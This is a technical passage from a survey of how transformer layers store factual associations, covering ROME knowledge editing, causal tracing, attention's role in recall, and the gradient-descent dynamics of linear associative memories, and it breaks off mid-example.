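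| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model described Curie as a physician in several different wordings and still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics. Edits carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects unchanged most reliably when they were made at the subject's last token in a middle layer, the location that tracing had suggested.

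One outer product can write an association into a trained feed-forward matrix, and a single edit does little harm to similar subjects. This is good evidence that the matrix can work as a linear memory, but weaker evidence that training stored the original fact in the same way. The value v_* comes from an optimization on the model's answer, so it need not resemble anything training wrote there. Also, of all the changes to W that send k_* to v_*, the formula gives the one that least disturbs the outputs for typical keys, so it would be a sensible update even for a matrix that held no facts.

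### Editing works where tracing finds little

If ROME replaces a fact where the model stored it, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues checked one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) completes correctly. At nine layers, they compared the tracing effect with how well an edit worked.

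At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME overrode facts by editing layer 6 even when tracing placed them in layers 16 to 20.

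Edit success averaged above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was the same for paraphrases, similar subjects and GPT-2 XL, and for other kinds of edits, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The edit that most closely matched tracing forces the right answer from a noisy subject, and even there tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

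Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, whereas editing shows where a change can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to the conjecture of Meng and colleagues. They also credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, where ROME works better than elsewhere. But a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored, and many earlier studies had used edits to confirm where they had located a behaviour.

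### What attention contributes

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. They switched off parts of the computation one at a time in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model.

First they blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent. The last token therefore picks up the relation before it picks up the subject.

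They next examined what the vector at the subject's last token holds by the time attention reads it. They scored the vector against the output embeddings and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Removing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that token lowered the share by about 88 percent in GPT-2 XL, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent.

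At this stage, the right answer is rarely the top token in the subject's vector, and its average rank there is about 1,000. Attention usually moves it to the top. For 68.2 percent of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 percent for feed-forward layers.

Geva and colleagues also looked for associations in the attention weights. They multiplied each head's output-value matrix by the embeddings on both sides to get a score, u_j^T W e_i, for every pair of tokens. In 30.2 percent of the cases where attention supplied the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its ten highest scores for a subject token. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most links held hundreds each. This is direct evidence for the claim about form, because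 the subject-answer pairs come from the matrices without any edit. It is also evidence against the view that all facts are stored in feed-forward layers. The method is approximate, since a head in the middle of the network receives processed vectors instead of raw embeddings.

The roles of feed-forward and attention layers also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but found that factual associations in Qwen-based models were more concentrated in attention. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models by Jia, Li and colleagues, still lists storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses.

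### How many layers does one fact need?

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined where facts are located in two more recent open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 known facts for each. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the subject's vector after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the subject needed no further processing after layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

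They then searched for a path, meaning a small set of layers that is enough to produce the answer. The subject's vector passed only through the chosen layers, while the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. The average path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A third of the paths in Llama and more than three quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For over 80 percent of facts in both models, a second search found a different path that also worked. These second paths were longer and ended deeper in the network.

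Hochman and colleagues conclude that the usual picture of facts stored in specific feed-forward layers is "simplistic and misleading". They also offer an explanation for the mismatch Hase and colleagues found. If the model must process a subject in several steps, an edit can succeed by disrupting any one of them, wherever the fact is stored.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in a single layer. It does not show that every layer on a path stores part of the fact, because a layer may only transform what another has retrieved. The method treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate the role of feed-forward weights from that of attention weights. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the alternative paths in normal operation.

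By contrast, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers are a site of factual storage. The two views are compatible if "site" means all of a model's feed-forward layers together. The evidence from GPT-type models supports that reading, but not the claim that each fact is stored in a specific layer.

### Knowledge or patterns of words?

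In 2022, researchers proposed a stronger version of the claim about location, that two to five "knowledge neurons" hold each fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* by applying the same search method to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". By the same measures, grammatical number was as localized as facts were.

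Switching off these neurons shifted probabilities in the expected direction but reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that often appears with plural nouns but is grammatical without them. Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons track which words occur together. For facts, they cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and the data. Meng and colleagues had also found the neuron method weak on GPT-2 XL, where it raised the share of successful edits only from 22.2 to 28.7 percent. A ROME edit, which changes the whole matrix, reached 100 percent on the same test.

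Niu and colleagues also criticize ROME. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and Rome is the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They argue that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns", which don't count as knowledge.

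Much of this is compatible with associative memory. A matrix that maps France to Paris doesn't necessarily also map Paris to France, and Meng and colleagues had said that reversing a fact takes a second edit. It's also unsurprising that grammar and facts use the same weights, since a matrix stores whatever pairs lower the training loss. The toothache example is harder to reconcile with this view, because it suggests that the key for a subject depends on its wording, so that two names for the same thing have separate entries. This is a reason not to call the stored pairs "facts" in the ordinary sense, but the matrix could still be storing pairs.

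### What happens to the old fact

An edit that truly changes a fact should also change what follows from it. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation that tested this. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that the person studied in Boston, not Dublin. Edits passed such tests about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for tests that simply rephrased the edited fact.

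In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how ROME works. They studied ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass. For each combination of method and model, they trained a single mask to restore the original answers by setting a fixed selection of weights in the edited matrix to zero. They trained each mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on others.

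On GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10 percent of the weights in the edited layer reversed 82 percent of held-out ROME edits. Masks for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 reversed 79 and 68 percent, and masks for MEMIT edits reversed between 70 and 78 percent. Edits of unrelated facts therefore share a component. When the mask was active during editing, the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98 to 38 percent.

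The shared component appears to act through attention. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the signal from the edited layer 35 times as strong as normal. Later attention layers responded far more to it, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit masks the original fact without erasing it, and that this is why related facts don't change.

The reversals are convincing evidence that the original answer survives in the weights. This weakens the argument that ROME shows where facts are stored, because the edit didn't remove the stored pair. Suppression is a less secure explanation for why edits don't carry over to related facts. If a model stores "studied at Trinity College" and "studied in Dublin" as separate pairs, a perfect edit of one would leave the other unchanged. The separability claim therefore predicts this failure, and suppression isn't needed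 to explain it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still lists such "superficial editing" as an open problem.

### Damage from repeated edits

Harm to unrelated facts is a more serious problem for separability, and even one edit can cause it. Holmov and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and a few edits pushed perplexity above one million. The same method barely affected Llama 3.2, where perplexity rose from 9.46 to 9.59.

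Editing problems get worse over long series of edits. *ALOE* (2026) compared editing methods on series of up to 1,301 edits. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their success on CounterFact, so later edits had overwritten earlier ones or broken the model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) also describes unrelated behaviour drifting further as MEMIT edits accumulate.

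*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) traces the damage to overlap between stored keys. A ROME edit leaves the output for another key unchanged only if the two keys are perpendicular after rescaling by C. The paper found this overlap in every real language model it tested. The distribution of overlaps centres on zero with heavy tails, so most pairs of facts hardly affect each other, but a few interfere strongly.

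This pattern fits a linear memory in superposition, where small amounts of interference between pairs add up over many edits. The pairs are only approximately separable, so an engineer can change one fact with little harm, but not a thousand in a row by the same method. Some of the damage may also come from the edits themselves, since ROME forces the weights to store each new pair exactly, however large a change that requires. Training writes its associations in many small steps, and each step can correct some of the interference from earlier ones.

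## How does a gradient step write an association into a matrix?

For a single matrix with fixed embeddings, a gradient step adds one outer product for each training example. The input vector is the example's input embedding, and the output vector is the correct output embedding minus an average of all output embeddings, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Gradient descent therefore builds a weighted sum of outer products, even though nobody designs the matrix as a memory. Something similar happens in every weight matrix of a deep network, but there the output vector is harder to interpret.

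### The gradient for one matrix

Suppose the model sees input i and the correct output is y. The score of output j is s_j = u_j^T W e_i, and the cross-entropy loss is

loss = log(sum over j of exp(s_j)) − s_y

The derivative of the loss with respect to s_j is p_j for a wrong output and p_j − 1 for the correct one. The derivative of s_j with respect to W is the outer product u_j e_i^T. Multiplying the two and adding over all outputs gives

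gradient = (ū_i − u_y) e_i^T, where ū_i = sum over j of p_j u_j

The vector ū_i is the model's expected output embedding for input i. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so with step size η the update is

W ← W + η (u_y − ū_i) e_i^T

Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, write the same gradient in terms of differences between output embeddings, using the identity u_y − ū_i = Σ_j p_j (u_y − u_j). The update thus moves W e_i towards the correct output embedding and away from each wrong one, most strongly from those to which the model assigns the highest probability.

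Without the subtraction of ū_i, one pass over the data would produce the Hebbian sum. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) points out that a single gradient step on the "correlation loss", which rewards only a high score for the correct output, gives exactly that sum. Cross-entropy also depends on the scores of the wrong outputs.

The update gets smaller as the prediction improves. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses the fact that the size of an outer product is the product of its two vectors' lengths. Here, the length of e_i is fixed, and the length of u_y − ū_i depends on the error. If the output embeddings are perpendicular and one wrong output has all the remaining probability, the length of u_y − ū_i is 1.27 when the correct output has probability 0.1, 0.71 at 0.5 and 0.014 at 0.99.

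*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) used gradients to study how language models choose German definite articles. The models often predicted the right article so confidently that its gradient was close to zero, which made the method unstable. The study therefore used gradients for other articles.

### The sum that training builds

Averaged over the training data, a gradient step changes the weight on u_j e_i^T by

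η p(i) (p(j | i) − p̂(j | i))

where p(i) is the frequency of input i, p(j | i) is how often j follows it in the data, and p̂(j | i) is the model's current probability. The weight rises while the model underestimates the pair and falls while it overestimates it. After any number of steps, the matrix has the form

W = α_0 W_0 + sum over i, j of a_ij u_j e_i^T

where W_0 is the starting matrix. This is the first lemma of Bietti and colleagues. The factor α_0 is one unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The loss is convex in W, so gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches the lowest possible loss. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, the model's probabilities then come close to the frequencies in the data.

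In a model with many more tokens than dimensions, the embeddings normally span the whole space, so any d-by-d matrix can be written as a weighted sum of these outer products. How the weights arise is therefore more informative than the form of the sum. Without weight decay, a_ij is the accumulated gap between how often the data contained the pair and how often the model predicted it.

The random starting matrix W_0 remains in the sum but hardly affects retrieval. Like the random remapping matrices, it adds only about 1/sqrt(d) to each score, or 0.03 when d = 1,000. With 50,000 possible outputs, the largest of these random contributions for a given input is about 0.13. An association much stronger than that is still retrieved, and training can keep strengthening it while W_0 stays the same or decays.

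### Two steps on the three-pair example

The example of three pairs in two dimensions shows what subtracting ū_i does. The Hebbian sum gave e_3 a score of zero for every output. For the gradient step, W starts at zero and the three pairs are equally frequent. The step size on the mean loss is 3, so each pair's update has weight one.

At the start every score is zero and every output has probability 1/3. The expected output embedding is therefore the same for all inputs, ū = (0.133, 0.067). The first step gives

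W = Hebbian sum − ū (e_1 + e_2 + e_3)^T

with first row (0.427, −0.72) and second row (−0.587, 0.24). For the second step, we compute new probabilities from this matrix and add three new outer products.

| Steps | Input | Score of u_1 | Score of u_2 | Score of u_3 | Margin | Probability of correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e_1 | 0.427 | −0.587 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 46% |
| 1 | e_2 | −0.72 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 42% |
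| 1 | e_3 | −0.32 | −0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 47% |
| 2 | e_1 | 0.850 | −0.886 | 0.199 | 0.651 | 59% |
| 2 | e_2 | −1.082 | 0.584 | 0.182 | 0.401 | 54% |
| 2 | e_3 | −0.356 | −0.064 | 0.265 | 0.329 | 44% |

After one step, e_1 and e_3 retrieve the right outputs, but e_2 has a tie between u_2 and u_3. The vector ū points slightly towards u_1 and u_2 and away from u_3, so subtracting it lowers the scores of u_1 and u_2 and raises the score of u_3. This breaks the three-way tie for e_3, but it also makes the scores of u_2 and u_3 equal for e_2.

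After two steps, all three inputs retrieve the right output, and the mean loss has fallen from 1.10 to 0.80 and then to 0.65. But the correct score for e_3 fell from 0.32 to 0.265, because the update for e_3 raised it by 0.91 while the updates for e_1 and e_2 lowered it by 0.34 and 0.63. The next section follows this interference over many steps.

With perpendicular embeddings there is no such competition, and Cabannes and colleagues show that one large enough step then learns every association.

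### Squared loss and the delta rule

Cross-entropy only compares scores. An older alternative is to ask the matrix to reproduce each output embedding exactly, using the squared loss ½ |W e_i − u_y|². Its gradient step is

W ← W + η (u_y − W e_i) e_i^T

This is the classical delta rule, which has the same form as the cross-entropy update but with the matrix's output W e_i in place of the expected output embedding ū_i. If e_i has length one and η = 1, a single update makes W e_i equal to u_y. ROME, the editing method from the previous section, makes the same correction but rescales the input side to protect other stored keys.

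The two losses can lead to different matrices. In the three-pair example, a step of size 3 on the mean squared loss takes W from zero to the Hebbian sum. The gradient there is zero because the errors on the first two pairs cancel the error on the third, and no other matrix has a lower squared loss. The delta rule therefore stops after one step, with every output still tied at a score of zero for e_3. Gradient descent on cross-entropy continues past this point because the third pair still has a high loss, and it reaches a matrix that retrieves all three pairs.

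Some recent sequence layers apply the delta rule while they read an input. In DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention discussed by Zhong and colleagues, each new token makes a delta-rule update to the matrix built from the context instead of adding a plain outer product. In *VisionHOPE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a related rule in an image model. They explain that the layer writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key, so it can revise old associations when successive keys are similar.

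### Inputs that carry other information

The derivation so far assumes the input is a single token's embedding. In a transformer, the input is usually a sum of vectors, and a single update writes the whole sum into the matrix, including the irrelevant parts. Averaging over many examples can remove those parts.

Bietti and colleagues work through a case where the input is e_y + p_t, the embedding of the correct token plus a vector for a random position. All N tokens are equally common and W starts at zero. Averaged over the data, the first step gives

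W = (η/N) sum over k of u_k (μ_k − μ)^T

where μ_k is the average input when the correct output is k, and μ is the average of all inputs. Both averages contain the same mean position vector, which cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the outer product of u_k with e_k minus the mean token embedding. The correct output then scores about η/N, while wrong outputs score around η/N², so the matrix ignores position after a single step.

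The calculation assumes unlimited data and nearly perpendicular embeddings. With few examples, the position vectors don't cancel completely, and the matrix also stores accidental links between positions and tokens.

### Layers inside a deep network

No training example specifies the correct output of a middle layer. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a deep network, instead gives the layer an error vector δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the layer computes W x_t at position t of the text, its update is

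W ← W − η (sum over t of δ_t x_t^T)

For the single matrix above, δ is ū_i − u_y, which gives the earlier formula. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) shows that if the same input x comes in again, one such outer product shifts the layer's output by −η |x|² δ. By the same algebra, it shifts the output for a different input x' by −η (x · x') δ, which is the interference from the update.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applies this formula to the whole course of training. The weight matrix of any linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its starting matrix W_0 plus a sum of outer products, one for each training input. Each outer product combines a training input with an update vector. The layer's response to a new input x is therefore W_0 x plus the sum of these update vectors, each weighted by the dot product of x with the corresponding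 training input. If x is perpendicular to every training input, the response is only W_0 x. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics goes back to the 1960s.

They also remark that nothing is "forgotten" in this form and that only retrieval limits what the layer can recall. This is true of a system that keeps every update, but the matrix keeps only their sum. Opposite updates cancel in the sum, so the individual updates generally can't be recovered from it.

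*Nested Learning* (2025) describes backpropagation as storing a mapping from each layer's inputs to its error signals. This holds for every linear layer, but it is a weaker claim than saying the layer stores France and Paris as a pair, because an error signal is a correction that suited the rest of the network at one moment in training.

In a feed-forward layer, a gradient step changes both the stored keys and the stored values. Let h_r = f(k_r · x) be the activation of neuron r. For one position, the updates are

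v_r ← v_r − η h_r δ

k_r ← k_r − η f'(k_r · x) (v_r · δ) x

Each value moves in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the neuron's activation. The step adds a copy of the input to a neuron's key if a stronger response from that neuron would reduce the loss, and subtracts one if a stronger response would increase the loss. With ReLU, the keys and values of inactive neurons don't change. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) calls the change to the keys "imprint" and the change to the values "shift".

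The key-query matrix of an attention head stores pairs of vectors from two positions. Its gradient is the sum over earlier positions s of r_s x_s x_t^T, where x_s and x_t are the vectors at position s and the current position t, and r_s is the derivative of the loss with respect to the attention score of position s. The update strengthens the link from x_t to x_s if attending to s would reduce the loss by more than the head's current mixture does. Katz and Wolf give GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of" with "Florence" as the target. In the head with the largest such signal, the update increases attention to "Italy" and reduces attention to "France".

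When the attention matrix is a product of two thinner matrices, U V, a gradient step that would add u e^T to the product instead adds u (V e)^T to U and (U^T u) e^T to V. Each factor then stores the pair with one side changed: U stores it with e mapped through V, and V stores it with u mapped through U^T.

### When embeddings and other layers also change

Training normally changes the embeddings and all the layers together. Each outer product stores the vectors from the time of its update, but the model later reads the matrix with newer ones. If an input embedding and an output embedding have each turned until their dot product with their old version is 0.9, the old update contributes 0.81 of its original strength to the score. Later updates can restore the lost strength, because a weaker score produces a larger error.

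The problem is also no longer convex, because the best W depends on the embeddings and vice versa. Embeddings can also store some of the associations in place of W, as a later section discusses.

Normalization layers also change the updates. Bietti and colleagues find that if the network rescales W e_i to length one before computing the scores, the gradient leaves out the part of each output embedding along W e_i. Once W e_i points towards u_y, the matrix receives almost no further update in that direction. They expect this to limit weight growth and to give rare and common tokens more similar strengths in the memory.

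Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, is closer to the fixed-embedding case. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) models a gradient step on a new fact as adding one more outer product to the matrix that holds the old facts. The derivation approximates the stored keys as fixed.

### Reading gradients as words

Katz and colleagues looked for these outer products in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. For each of 100 CounterFact prompts, they computed the gradient that would push the model towards a new answer.

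A prompt of n tokens should give each feed-forward matrix a gradient made of n outer products, one per position. The rank of the gradient is the smallest number of outer products that can sum to it. In an experiment, the rank equalled the prompt length more than 98.5 percent of the time outside the last layer. In the last layer it was one, because the loss depended only on the final token's prediction and no later attention layer could carry the error to other positions. This mostly confirms the algebra, but it also shows that the gradient of a matrix with millions of entries can be written as a few pairs of vectors.

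They then turned the error vectors into words by scoring them against the output embeddings. The error vector at the top of the network is ū − u_y, where the correct token has a negative weight. The residual stream passes this vector down to every earlier layer, so part of it should appear in all their updates. Gradient descent subtracts the error vector, so the update promotes the tokens with the lowest scores.

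For the prompt "Obama grew up in" with the target "Paris", the error vectors in most layers of the smallest GPT-2 model decoded to "Paris", and some others decoded to related words such as "Macron". In GPT-2 XL, the largest updates to the stored values came from the subject's tokens in the first layers and from the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the network. Most other positions had almost no effect.

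The readings show that, in much of the network, a gradient step writes something close to the target's output embedding into the stored values. The readings are less clear in the earliest layers, and Katz and colleagues do not settle whether those layers represent words differently.

Katz and colleagues also tested an edit that skips the backward pass. They ran the prompt once, took the hidden activations x at its last token in a chosen feed-forward layer, and added the single Hebbian update η u_y x^T to that layer's second matrix. On 1,000 CounterFact prompts in GPT-2 XL, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as the leading editing methods. ROME did better on paraphrases and on leaving other facts unchanged.

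A plain outer product with the target's embedding is therefore enough to change an answer. But Katz and colleagues caution that the update may only make one word more likely, without changing anything that resembles a stored fact, because the residual stream carries whatever a layer writes through to the output. Their experiments also use a single prompt and plain gradient descent, whereas ordinary training averages gradients over many texts and usually uses optimizers such as Adam. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient, so its updates are no longer exact sums of these outer products.

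### Early training on real text

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) ask what gradient descent writes when all the layers of a transformer train together on ordinary text. They study an attention-only transformer with one-hot token vectors and very small initial weights. They approximate the gradient by its leading term, which dominates while the weights are small.

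After s steps, the output matrix is approximately s η B, where

B_ij = p(i) (p(j | i) − 1/N)

and N is the vocabulary size. This is the average update from the single-matrix case, with the model still giving every token a probability of 1/N. The first associations in the output matrix are thus a table of which words follow which. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, "red" is linked to "car" and "balloon".

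The value matrices start to change at the second step, because their gradient passes through the output matrix. Their leading term combines the word-pair table with a table of which words tend to appear earlier in the text, which links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The key-query matrices start to change at the third step, through a product of the same statistics.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories and compared the weights with the formulas by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. With a small learning rate, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). With a learning rate ten times larger, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and still above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The approximation held for much longer than the theorem guarantees, which is only about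 five steps for the small learning rate.

They also looked at Pythia-1.4B, a language model with feed-forward layers and public checkpoints from throughout its training. Early in training, the relationships between tokens in its layers closely matched the predicted ones, except in the attention weights of the first layer. The match then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. This comparison is less direct because it uses correlations between token representations instead of the weights themselves. It also ends at step 512.

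These results are good evidence that gradient descent on real text starts by writing the outer products that the theory predicts. But the one-hot vectors in the small model don't overlap, so it doesn't have the kind of interference shown in the three-pair example. The early associations are also mostly word sequences and shared topics. Co-occurrence is enough to link "fish" and "pond", whereas a fact like the capital of France depends on both a subject and a relation.

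## What happens when many associations are learned in the same matrix?

Associations in one matrix affect each other during training whenever their embeddings overlap. If the matrix has room for all of them, gradient descent eventually retrieves every one, although a large step on a frequent association can temporarily erase a rare one and make the loss jump. If it doesn't, some associations stay wrong, and the matrix with the lowest loss doesn't always retrieve the most associations. Cabannes and colleagues developed this theory for a single matrix with fixed embeddings. More recent experiments on language models have found related effects, mostly during fine-tuning.

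### Training as a system of interacting scores

Write w_ij for the score u_j^T W e_i. A gradient step on the mean loss adds one outer product per input to W, so it changes each score by

change in w_ij = η × sum over k of p(k) (e_k · e_i) (u_j · (u_y(k) − ū_k))

Here p(k) is the frequency of input k, u_y(k) is its correct output embedding, and ū_k is again the model's expected output embedding. The model's probabilities depend only on the scores, so we can compute the whole course of training from the overlaps, the frequencies and the starting scores, without W. Cabannes and colleagues call the scores interacting particles.

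A step on input k changes the scores of input i only if e_k and e_i overlap. If two inputs overlap positively and have the same correct output, learning one helps the other. For example, if Lyon and Marseille have similar embeddings, a step that moves one towards France also moves the other towards France. Lyon and Liège would compete if their embeddings were similar, because a step that moves Lyon towards France would also move Liège away from Belgium.

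### Without overlap, margins grow logarithmically

Suppose the input embeddings have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and there are only two outputs. Take an input i whose correct output is u_1, and let m be its margin. The model gives the wrong output a probability of 1/(1 + exp(m)), so the error vector u_1 − ū_i is (u_1 − u_2)/(1 + exp(m)). One step therefore raises the margin by η c/(1 + exp(m)), where c = p(i) |u_1 − u_2|². In gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, this becomes

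(1 + exp(m)) dm = c dt

If the margin starts at zero, integrating both sides gives

m + exp(m) = 1 + ct

Early on, the margin m grows in proportion to ct. Later the exponential dominates and m is close to log(ct), because the error is small for a pair the model already gets right. The table compares a frequent pair (c = 1) with one ten times rarer (c = 0.1).

| Time t | Frequent pair's margin | Rare pair's margin | Ratio of rare to frequent |
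|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 2.18 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 4.57 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 11.51 | 0.83 |

The rare pair's margin follows the same curve as the frequent pair's but takes ten times as long to reach each point. Both margins keep growing while the difference between them approaches log 10, or about 2.3, so their ratio approaches one. In the limit, W therefore points in a direction that gives every pair equal weight, regardless of frequency. Cabannes and colleagues prove a similar result for more than two outputs when the output embeddings are also perpendicular.

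Training approaches this limit very slowly. Even at t = 1,000,000, the rare pair's margin is 17 percent smaller, so frequency still matters in any training run of realistic length. Late in training, a pair's loss is about 1/(ct), where c is proportional to the pair's frequency. Each pair therefore contributes about the same amount to the mean loss, and most of the remaining loss comes from rare pairs because there are so many of them. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found the same order of learning in language models, which learn frequent tokens early and rare ones much later.

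### How a frequent pair can erase a rare one

Now let two inputs of length one overlap by a, and give each its own output. The output embeddings are perpendicular and have length one. The margins change by

change in m_1 = 2η [p_1/(1 + exp(m_1)) − a p_2/(1 + exp(m_2))]

change in m_2 = 2η [p_2/(1 + exp(m_2)) − a p_1/(1 + exp(m_1))]

If a is zero or negative, neither pair harms the other. If a is positive, each pair's progress lowers the other's margin. Starting from a zero matrix, both exponentials equal one, and the first step gives the rarer pair a margin of

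m_2 = −η (a p_1 − p_2)

This is negative whenever a p_1 is larger than p_2. The cross-entropy loss of a pair with a negative margin is at least the absolute value of that margin, so the mean loss after one step is at least η (a p_1 − p_2) p_2. With a = 0.95, p_1 = 0.75 and η = 10, this bound is about 1.16, while the loss before the step is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The bound grows in proportion to η, so a large enough step can make the loss spike arbitrarily high.

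The next table follows this example further, using the two equations above.

| Step | Frequent pair's margin | Rare pair's margin | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5.13 | −4.63 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.05 | −2.91 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 1.59 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 7.24 | −5.39 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 5.49 | −2.38 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 1.72 | 2.33 | 0.15 |

After the first step, the model gives the frequent pair's correct output a probability of over 99 percent, so that pair produces almost no further update. The model now gets the rare pair almost completely wrong, so that pair produces a large update. The second step corrects the model's prediction for the rare pair but worsens its prediction for the frequent pair. These swings continue for a while, and at step 4 the model gets even the frequent pair wrong.

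They die out because the inputs are not identical. Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the margins changes by

2η (1 − a) [p_1/(1 + exp(m_1)) + p_2/(1 + exp(m_2))]

which is always positive. Each swing therefore leaves a small gain, and as the margins grow, the errors and the swings shrink. From step 15 on, both pairs are always right. The difference between the margins eventually settles at log(p_1/p_2), here 1.10, while both grow logarithmically. Cabannes and colleagues prove this for gradient flow. For gradient descent with any step size, they prove that the difference stays bounded while the sum keeps growing, so both margins eventually become positive.

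### Why large steps can still be faster

With η = 1 instead of 10, the loss in this example falls at every step, but the model doesn't retrieve the rare pair until about step 50. Learning what distinguishes the two inputs is slow because progress is proportional to η (1 − a). A larger step size speeds this up even while the margins swing. After the swings end, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/(ηt), where t now counts steps, so a large step size still helps.

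Cabannes and colleagues counted the gradient descent steps needed to reach perfect accuracy for many combinations of overlap, frequency imbalance and step size. Larger step sizes usually reduced the number of steps, but very large ones could increase it when the two frequencies were closer to equal.

A memory with two outputs is a case of logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, so results from that field apply. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, study data that the model can classify perfectly. They prove that, for a large enough step size η, the unstable phase lasts at most a number of steps that grows like a power of log η. The earlier general bound was proportional to η. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that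 training can also converge quickly without an unstable phase, using step sizes that increase during training.

### When there is too little room

When there are more inputs than dimensions, the matrix typically cannot retrieve every pair. Whenever it can't, some pairs will still be wrong after training, and these can include even the most frequent ones. A small two-dimensional example shows how this happens, again with perpendicular output embeddings of length one.

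- e_1 = (1, 0) with output u_1 and frequency 0.4
- e_2 = (0.96, 0.28) with output u_2 and frequency 0.3
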